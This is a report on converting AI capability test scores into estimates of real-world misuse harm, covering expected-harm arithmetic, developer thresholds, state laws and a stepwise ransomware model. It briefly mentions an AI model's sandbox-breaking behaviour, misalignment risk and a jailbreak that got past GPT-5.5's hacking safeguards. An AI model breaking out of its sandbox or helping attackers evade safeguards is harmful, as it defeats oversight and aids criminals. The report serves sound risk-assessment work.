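# From AI capability scores to estimates of real-world harm when attackers adapt

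## What a capability score measures and what a risk estimate must add

AI developers and government testing institutes check new models for dangerous capabilities, chiefly in hacking and weapons-relevant biology. These tests usually produce a capability score, which is the model's measured result on a set of tasks. People deciding whether to release a model need to know something different, which is how much harm real attackers would cause if they gained access to it and adapted to obstacles. Estimating that harm from the score is a problem of risk assessment. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long practiced risk assessment, but the methods for AI are only a few years old.

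In a test reported in November 2026, the AI company Anthropic's model Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

Nobody can work out from the 89.6% score how much harm releasing Mythos 5.2 would do. The score doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, whether they could turn a flaw into a working break-in, or whether their victims had already installed the fix. It also doesn't distinguish between ways of releasing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards,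 meaning measures that keep attackers from using a model's dangerous capabilities. Organisations must apply for Mythos. Pogorelec reports that Fable's filters block the writing of exploits (code that makes use of a flaw) and that an older model answers such requests instead. Because the release conditions differ, there is no reason to expect the same harm from both, even though the underlying capability is the same.

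The same mismatch appears between companies. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on a range of hacking tests. Yet, as The Decoder noted, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT while Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group.

### If-then practice

Capability tests take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a whole attack. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous output from the model by any means they can think of.

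Developers mostly use the results in "if-then" rules: if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the developer applies certain safeguards. The levels differ between companies and, increasingly, between laws. Developers can also apply safeguards when testing fails to rule out danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

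Rules of this kind are useful because they need no forecast of what criminals will do, and a developer can act on them before anyone is harmed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds a full harm model for hacking, but its lowest proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures in that model. The trigger is whether an AI model can complete a simulated network attack at all, since a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a particular percentage.

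An if-then rule does not measure the risk itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that without this measurement, a developer cannot know how far the safeguards reduce the risk, or defend the claim that they are sufficient. They add that such rules treat each capability in isolation, although capabilities interact in a real attack and much of the risk depends on the attacker and the target. Some rules are also vague about what triggers them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have crossed it.

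### Capability, uplift and risk

People often confuse capability, uplift and risk. *Capability* is what a model can do. *Uplift* is how much AI help changes the number, success or damage of attacks, compared with a baseline in which attackers have no useful AI help. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat the capability score as an input to a risk model. The score is evidence about a source of risk, and the risk model has to convert it into units of harm and likelihood.

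A highly capable model can give an attacker little uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from a Washington think tank, proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may write fluent propaganda for someone who has no audience, or explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges. In both cases, the constraint that matters remains. A state laboratory that already has the equipment could gain much more from the same explanation, so uplift depends on the attacker as well as the model.

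*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as the performance of people working with the model divided by that of people working without it. If 20% of volunteers complete a task with the model and 10% complete it with ordinary web search, the uplift is 2. Red-team exercises rarely yield this number because they tend to stop once the model has produced something harmful and seldom include a group working without AI.

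Even a well-measured ratio is not enough to estimate risk. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% gives the same ratio of 2 as a rise from 10% to 20%, but may matter far less. If people never succeed without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the closest scrutiny is needed. Uplift on one step also may not make people more likely to complete the whole task. The CSIS essay cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself.

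### The expected-harm formula

The usual way to join these pieces is a multiplication:

**expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success**

Expected harm here means average harm per year. Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to each attack pathway separately and add up the results. A pathway is one type of attacker, target and method, broken into the steps that must succeed. Murray and colleagues use the same structure but split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI help could draw in new criminals, lead existing ones to attack more often, or both.

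In an invented pathway, criminal gangs extort medium-sized firms by locking their files. Without AI help, the gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The baseline expected harm is therefore 1,000 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $100 million a year. Suppose a new model appears that the gangs can use freely. Attempts rise to 1,500 a year and the success rate to 8%, while the cost of each success stays the same. Expected harm becomes 1,500 × 0.08 × $2 million, or $240 million a year.

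Subtracting the baseline gives the harm added by AI help, which is $140 million a year. Without the subtraction, the estimate would include $100 million of crime that was happening anyway.

Because the factors multiply, an estimator cannot simply add up their separate effects. In the example, more attempts alone would have added $50 million and a better success rate alone $60 million, but together they add $140 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Expected harm is also an average, so different risks can produce the same figure. Fifty break-ins a year at $2 million each and a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster both have an expected harm of $100 million a year, but a government might reasonably treat them very differently.

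### Three responses that change the harm and not the score

Suppose the model in the example scored 80% on a hacking benchmark. That score is fixed on the day of the test, but the harm can change afterward as attackers and defenders respond to the release. The table continues this invented example.

| What happens after release | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Above the no-AI baseline |
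|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold and attackers mostly carry on as before | 1,100 | 5% | $110 million | $10 million |
| Attackers work around the safeguards | 1,500 | 8% | $240 million | $140 million |
| Safeguards hold, but attackers switch to a weaker model without any | 1,300 | 6% | $156 million | $56 million |
| Attackers work around the safeguards, and firms use AI to fix their systems | 1,500 | 4% | $120 million | $20 million |

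**Attackers work around safeguards.** They may rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking parts or find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged for the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Repairs do work against known techniques. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in over 99% of cases a new filter stopped the technique that had prompted US export controls. But success against a known technique is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop the next one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)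 notes in its second key update that attackers routinely devise new techniques. It also cites some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

**Attackers switch** to another method, target or model. Anterola and colleagues model an intruder who can enter a network either by phishing (tricking someone into handing over access) or by exploiting a software flaw. A safeguard that blocks help with only one of these may therefore achieve less than its block rate suggests. AI help may also let attackers reach larger and better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call target uplift. This changes both the chance of success and the harm each success causes.

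Switching to another model is easiest when its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, because the user can then remove the safeguards. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. Its later measurements showed a narrower gap, but AISI warned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

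Switching also makes it harder to tell how much harm a release has caused. In the table's third row, AI enables $56 million of harm even though the new model's safeguards held. If the weaker model was already available, that harm would have occurred without the release. If attackers do get round the new model's safeguards, the release raises harm from $156 million to $240 million. It therefore adds $84 million, not the $140 million given by comparison with a no-AI baseline. That baseline shows the total harm from AI help, but a decision about one release also requires a comparison with the tools attackers would otherwise use.

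**Defenders improve.** Owners can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for set-up errors in a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. In a statement quoted by Pogorelec, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead described a year of hardening the Firefox browser with successive Claude models, with each round leaving "fewer, subtler bugs to find". He also said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. A defender who keeps using last year's model may therefore miss many flaws that an attacker could find with this year's. Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. The CSIS essay mentions an American government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches.

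The first two responses make up adversarial adaptation, in which attackers change what they do because of safeguards, defences or new tools. Defenders' improvements have the opposite effect, though not necessarily at the same speed.

### When an estimate is good enough to decide on

A developer or regulator only needs to know whether the harm would exceed a limit. A *decision-grade estimate* is one whose whole plausible range falls on one side of that limit and stays there when attackers adapt. This is a working definition, not an established term in the field.

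Suppose the developer in the invented example will accept at most $100 million of added harm a year. The estimates range from $10 million to $140 million depending on how people respond, so even careful work on each row can't show whether the harm would stay within that limit. If the limit were $500 million, every row would fall well below it, and fairly crude inputs might be enough. Whether an estimate is decision-grade therefore depends on the limit as much as on the quality of the work. It also depends on which adaptations the estimator has tried, and the estimator needs to name them because nobody can try them all.

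Published estimates do not yet meet this standard. Anterola and colleagues find that public access to a model able to carry out a full simulated intrusion would add more than $1 billion of harm a year for every value of today's cybercrime losses they consider, but their conclusion about access for vetted customers changes with the assumptions. The finding on public access is close to the form that decision-makers need, but its inputs are illustrative values that the researchers chose, and varying the size of today's losses does not test what happens when attackers adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions at present. Part of the difficulty arises before any calculation, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier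 AI Risk Management*.

Murray and colleagues divide the modelling into six steps, from choosing scenarios to combining the estimates by simulation. The version below puts the decision first and includes the responses of attackers and defenders.

1. State the decision, the release conditions under consideration and the amount of harm that would change the answer.
2. Describe the attack pathways and estimate the harm each would do without AI help.
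3. Choose a capability test that bears on those pathways, and establish what its score does and does not measure.
4. Ask specialists, through a structured procedure, what that score implies for the number, success and damage of attacks.
5. Measure the effect of AI help directly, where it is safe to do so, in trials that compare people with and without the model.
6. Estimate how much useful access attackers would gain under each release condition despite the safeguards.
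7. Model how attackers would change their methods, targets and choice of model.
8. Add up the harm across pathways, including the defenders' response and the uncertainty in every input.
9. Check the result against real events, and decide which decisions it can support.

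## Start from the decision: what company thresholds and laws ask for

A harm estimate can settle a decision only if someone has already set the level of harm that would change it. That limit could come from a developer's safety policy or from the law. But two of the three leading developers define their limits as capabilities, so an estimator who starts from their policies has to supply a limit on harm. The main laws specify how large a disaster must be but not how likely it may be, so an estimator who starts from them has to supply the acceptable probability.

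### What the companies' thresholds measure

Leading developers set out their if-then rules in published safety policies. The table paraphrases the thresholds in three of them: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026); Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025).

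| Company | Cyber | Biological and chemical weapons | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | *Known weapons:* the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *Novel weapons:* the model can stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. | Capability |
| OpenAI | *High:* the model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. *Critical:* without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal. | *High:* the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. *Critical:* it enables experts to develop a highly dangerous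 new threat, or completes the engineering work without people. | Capability |
| Google | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A lower level covers significant but not severe harm. | Added expected harm |

Only Google's thresholds refer to expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High cyber threshold without meeting Google's. A model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended companies is High by OpenAI's wording, even if criminals already have an equally good tool. Google would have to judge whether the model added severe harm.

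That judgement still rests largely on capability tests. Google defines a critical level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and tests for them with "early warning evaluations". The thresholds don't include a number of deaths or dollars, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. A harm estimate could connect the test results to the thresholds' wording, but someone would first have to decide how much harm counts as "severe scale".

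The companies also measure change from different baselines. Google's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's for novel weapons is a team with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's for its High biology threshold is the tools available in 2021. None of them compares a release with the tools attackers would use without that release.

Google makes that comparison later, when it decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but two companies with similar models could each justify a release by pointing to the other's, and the total harm would rise even though neither had found that it was adding much. Anterola and colleagues warn of a related race to the bottom, in which one company's weak or unverifiable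 threshold pressures others to match it.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at each company. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too. At Google, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before an external release. For a critical level, it also reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

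Anthropic has moved away from firm commitments of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

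### The two models of April 2026

The difference between these policies had a practical effect in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with the safeguards its framework requires for High cyber capability. Mythos Preview did at least about as well on hacking tests, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for it to cross.

Anthropic considered a cyber threshold in version 2.2 of its policy, which described models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. The company wrote that the exact threshold and the safeguards it should trigger were not yet clear. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the category without resolving the question. Version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold.

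The policy's definition of catastrophe may explain the omission. Anthropic uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of hacking could cost many billions of dollars and still not meet that definition. In the 2026 commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with it.

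Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, so a company can be cautious without a formal threshold requiring it. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed even when it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but would rather see companies honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter. Outsiders can check whether a company followed a rule it published in advance, but they have much less to check when it relies on its own judgement.

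Neither company's threshold could show which release would do more harm, because that depends on how many attackers could access each model and how much it would help them.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers on the New York law. Company policies came first, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's AI Act.

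Both laws address catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, they define it as a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no maximum probability. Neither law gives a figure that a developer could use to judge whether a 1% yearly chance of such an event is acceptable, or a 0.001% chance.

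In California the damage must also come from a single incident, so the legal threshold cannot be compared directly with expected harm per year. In the invented example from the previous section, gangs with unrestricted AI help made 120 successful attacks a year, each causing $2 million in damage. Ten times as many successes would cause $2.4 billion in damage a year, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion attack adds only $50 million to expected annual harm, yet such an attack is the kind of event the law describes. Anterola and colleagues use the legal figure as a benchmark for annual harm but acknowledge that the two quantities don't match.

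SB 53 narrows the definition further by listing what the model must have done, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, which may exclude a criminal who uses a model as an assistant and directs each step. To inform both a company's decision and its legal duties, an estimator therefore needs, for each release condition, at least the added harm per year and the yearly chance of a single incident that meets the legal definition.

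The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about method. Signatories agree to model the most serious risks with at least "state-of-the-art" methods and to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. But the Code does not specify which methods qualify, and it accepts estimates in words as well as numbers. One developer could run a simulation with ranges for every input while another enters "unlikely" and "high impact" in a grid, and both could say they had followed the Code.

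### When a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed

Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 without a clear test result. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold (gentic.news, *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*). OpenAI warned in June that its coming models might reach its High capability rating in biology. It gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In the system card, OpenAI explained that the rating was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

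By 2026 the uncertainty had shifted to Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons and judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel ones, but applied protections for both. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reached the same judgement about novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

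MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the evidence behind a judgement of this kind. It found that most of Anthropic's case depended on the model failing in exercises with experts and non-experts, where it fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These failures matter because those skills are much of what a scarce specialist provides. But such failures are hard for outsiders to score, and a different team might get better work from the same model. The newest automated test for novel weapons that MCNAIR could find was an RNA design task introduced in May 2026 with an earlier model.

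gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards the answer "not crossed". If a company needs positive evidence to declare a crossing, a missing or weak test counts in favour of the lower rating. The article proposes intermediate warning levels to push the burden of proof the other way. Google has something similar in its alert thresholds, which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

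In August 2026, OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, this time for hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. The company had rated earlier models no higher than High. It tightened access to Astra, extended its monitoring to training and testing, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

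In this report's terms, "cannot rule out" means that the plausible range includes the threshold. Acting as if the model has crossed it is sensible when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. But this does not establish how much risk remains once the safeguards are running, which is the more important question for a model the company intends to release.

### How Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report reaches "low"

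Anthropic now tries to answer that question in periodic assessments of its models. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misaligned AI systems (systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no separate analysis of criminals using the models for hacking.

The report is most formal about misalignment, where Anthropic multiplies the probability that a problem occurs by the harm it would cause and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This is close to the expected-harm formula, but Anthropic describes the terms in words instead of numbers. For example, it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and the resulting harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that it is useful when nobody can measure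 the terms. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an August 2026 essay on the report, says the report treats weapons even less formally.

The argument for a low risk rating differs between the two weapons thresholds. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help with known weapons, so a low rating there has to rest mainly on safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. For novel weapons, Anthropic can also argue that the models do not yet replace the scarce specialists. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic rated both risks low but expressed substantial uncertainty about the novel one.

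The same report disclosed a failure in the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap in February, when it rated the risk from known weapons "very low". It has since changed that rating to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists.

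Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the gap may have added little risk. But the change from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how much it added, because Anthropic's estimate could have doubled or risen a hundredfold. A numerical model would have included the share of exchanges that the classifiers covered and the number of people in the uncovered group. Anthropic could then have corrected those inputs and published how much its estimate changed.

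Mowshowitz observes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low", "low" and "medium". Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean a 1% chance a year and another takes it to mean 0.01%. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year for the first reader and $1 million for the second. Both could agree with the report's conclusion and still disagree about whether the release was acceptable.

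The ratings could not be compared with SB 53 even if their words were defined, because the company and the law describe different events. Anthropic's policy explicitly leaves statutory definitions of catastrophe to separate compliance documents. Its novel-weapons threshold concerns weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more, while the law applies once an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The chance of a global pandemic could be low while the chance of an attack that harms 60 people is considerably higher, so a rating of the first risk cannot be used as a rating of the second.

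### Comparison with earlier models and tests of single bottlenecks

Because absolute risk is hard to estimate, companies often compare a new model with one already in use, or test whether it can get past a single obstacle that stops most attackers.

Google uses the first method to decide when a new version of a model needs a full assessment. It looks for meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, then asks whether they could undermine the earlier case for release. Anthropic has a related rule for its Risk Reports. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, if a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how it changes the previous report's conclusions.

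Such comparisons are easy to make, and they cancel some errors. If a test exaggerates every model's ability by the same amount, the difference between two models may still be informative. Comparisons can also show when ability is rising too fast to treat a new model as a minor update. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI's score on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

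But a comparison depends on the earlier judgement being right. A model that Anthropic called no riskier than its February models would have inherited the February rating, which the company later revised. Small increases can also add up. If each of five successive models raises expected harm by 10%, each may look much like the one before, but after the fifth, expected harm is 61% higher. A developer can limit this by comparing every model with a fixed reference point as well as with its predecessor.

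The bottleneck method starts from the fact that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to map attack scenarios and look for the stages where AI help would be necessary or especially valuable. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a bottleneck test, since it depends on whether a model can replace the specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier.

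An estimator can find an upper limit on an attack's chance of success by measuring only a bottleneck. If one unavoidable step succeeds only 1% of the time even with the model's help, the whole attack cannot succeed more than 1% of the time, however good the model is at the other steps. This makes the method attractive in biology, where testing a whole attack would be unacceptable.

The bound holds only if attackers cannot avoid the bottleneck. A team that lacks a specialist might recruit one, buy the missing component or choose a simpler weapon. Mowshowitz accepts the scarce-expert scenario as a reasonable main case but worries that the revised threshold excludes other routes. Passing a bottleneck test also doesn't show that a model makes an attack possible, because attackers may still be stuck at another step.

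### Using risk estimates to place the threshold

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way to combine harm estimates with capability tests. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how much risk is acceptable, such as a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer directly to what people want to avoid, but they think current estimates are too unreliable to decide individual releases.

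They therefore recommend three steps. A company first sets a risk threshold. It then uses risk models to work out what level of capability would reach that threshold, and sets its capability threshold accordingly. When a new model arrives, the company decides mainly by testing for that capability. Anterola and colleagues say their calculations belong to the second step and do not determine release decisions.

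Take again the developer who will accept at most $100 million of added harm a year. For a public release, a risk model with invented figures gives these ranges:

| Score on a hacking test | Plausible added harm per year under public access |
|---|---|
| 40% | $10–60 million |
| 60% | $50–180 million |
| 80% | $120–400 million |

The whole range is below the limit at 40% and above it at 80%. At 60% the range includes the limit, so we can't tell from the model whether the limit would be exceeded. A cautious developer would set the capability threshold somewhat above 40%, and better evidence might later justify raising it.

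Using an unreliable estimate earlier in the process does not make it reliable, but doing the work in advance has practical advantages. Outside specialists have time to examine the estimate, and the developer can build in a margin for error. An estimate made in the week of a release is also much easier to skew, because people are waiting to launch a product that depends on the answer.

The threshold is valid only for the conditions in the risk model. If limiting access to vetted customers cut the harm to a tenth of that from public access, a model scoring 80% would add $12–40 million in harm a year, which is within the limit. If attackers found an easy way around the safeguards, even a score of 40% might be too high for a public release. A developer that uses this method has to record the release conditions and attacker behaviour it assumed, and recalculate the threshold when either changes.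 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would give risk estimates a more direct role in decisions as those estimates become more reliable, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

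## Describe the attack and estimate its harm without AI

A risk model can connect a test score to a limit on harm only if it describes particular attacks. "AI-assisted hacking" is too broad to estimate, because amateurs sending fake invoices and an intelligence agency stealing military plans differ in number, skill and the damage they do. The most developed method for choosing and describing attacks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general procedure, and the hacking study by Murray and colleagues, introduced earlier, applies it.

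### From 560 combinations to nine pathways

SaferAI's team lists possible pathways by combining attackers, targets and methods, drawn from existing catalogues where possible. For attackers, it uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It takes targets from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors, and methods from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. This produces 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

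The team kept attacks that have been common and removed implausible ones, such as amateurs sabotaging a power station. It also removed near-duplicates and attacks where it expected AI to make little difference. Working with four cybersecurity specialists, it chose nine pathways.

| Attacker level | Pathway |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, including fake payment requests to businesses |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords, then extorting the owner |
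| OC2 | Breaking in and selling the access to other criminals |
| OC3 | Flooding an online service with traffic until it stops working |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility |
| OC5 | Espionage against government and defence targets |

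The ransomware and sabotage pathways come in pairs so the team could look for signs that AI lets attackers take on larger, better-defended victims.

These selection rules are a sensible way to find where AI matters, but they make the list unrepresentative. Since the team dropped attacks where it expected AI to have little effect, the average effect across the nine probably overstates the effect on cybercrime as a whole. The preference for common attacks can lead to an underestimate, because it tends to exclude methods that criminals have rarely managed to use but that a stronger model might make practical. An estimator should keep a list of the rejected combinations, with the reason for each, and review it when a much more capable model appears.

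### Breaking an attack into steps

The team uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to describe what happens within a pathway. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", which are objectives such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. Under each tactic it lists "techniques", which are specific ways to achieve that objective.

The team includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. For ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm, 11 of the 14 tactics qualify. The team excludes persistence (keeping long-term access) because gangs now often finish within a day and can manage without it. It also excludes evading defences because the success rates of the other tactics already account for the chance of being caught.

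Deciding how finely to divide an attack takes judgement. A narrow step is easier to match with a capability test, and specialists can estimate it without considering the whole attack. But each division also risks omitting a route that attackers could take. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that specialists may each imagine a different mechanism for a narrow step, so that their combined estimates don't correspond to any coherent attack. For state attackers, whose methods are often unknown, the team works at the broader level of tactics.

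### When every step must succeed

If an attack needs every step, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances:

**P(attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

Each *p* is the chance of completing that step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Leaving out this condition can cause a large error. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true chance of completing both steps is 41%, because most gangs that complete the first step are skilled.

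The next table gives Murray and colleagues' best baseline guesses for a gang of about ten people attacking a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The right-hand column shows the running product of these figures as the attack proceeds.

| Step | Chance of passing this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerable firm and prepare the tools | 100% | 100% |
| Break in through an internet-facing system | 60% | 60% |
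| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Map the network | 85% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 12% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | 10% |
| Keep remote control of the malware | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Encrypt the firm's files | 80% | 6.4% |
| Get the firm to pay | 30% | 1.9% |

Each technical step has at least an even chance of success, but only about one attempt in 16 ends with encrypted files. Most of these guesses are very uncertain; the range for running malicious code, for example, is 20% to 90%. The team's model draws values from each full range, so its average may differ from the product of the best guesses.

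The team estimates that about ten gangs fit this description and that each makes about 200 attempts a year. Of those 2,000 attempts, about 128 would end in encryption and 38 in a payment. If each payment were $100,000, the amount such gangs hope for, they would collect about $3.8 million a year. The harm would be greater, because the 90 firms that refused to pay would still have to rebuild their systems. A model that treats payment as the last necessary step also has to count those firms' costs, because payments measure only the criminals' income.

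### What a bottleneck does

Suppose an AI model raised attackers' chance of breaking in from 60% to 100%. The number of firms with encrypted files would rise from 128 to 213 a year, an increase of 85. Now suppose the firms had divided their networks so well that intruders could spread to other machines only 5% of the time, instead of 65%. The same AI help would raise the number of victims from about 10 to 16 a year.

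Total success stays low in the second case because spreading through the network is a bottleneck. But it rises by the same proportion in both cases, about two-thirds, because the success probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. A bottleneck therefore limits the number of extra victims from a large gain at another step without cancelling the gain. Six or seven extra victims of ordinary ransomware may not matter much to a release decision, but raising a small probability by two-thirds could matter a great deal if the attack could kill thousands of people.

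The proportional increase can also be smaller than multiplying the probabilities suggests. If AI mainly helps gangs break into better-defended firms, or helps less skilled gangs break in at all, the additional break-ins will fail more often at the later steps. Anyone who raises the probability of one step therefore has to check whether the probabilities of the later steps still hold.

### When one of several routes is enough

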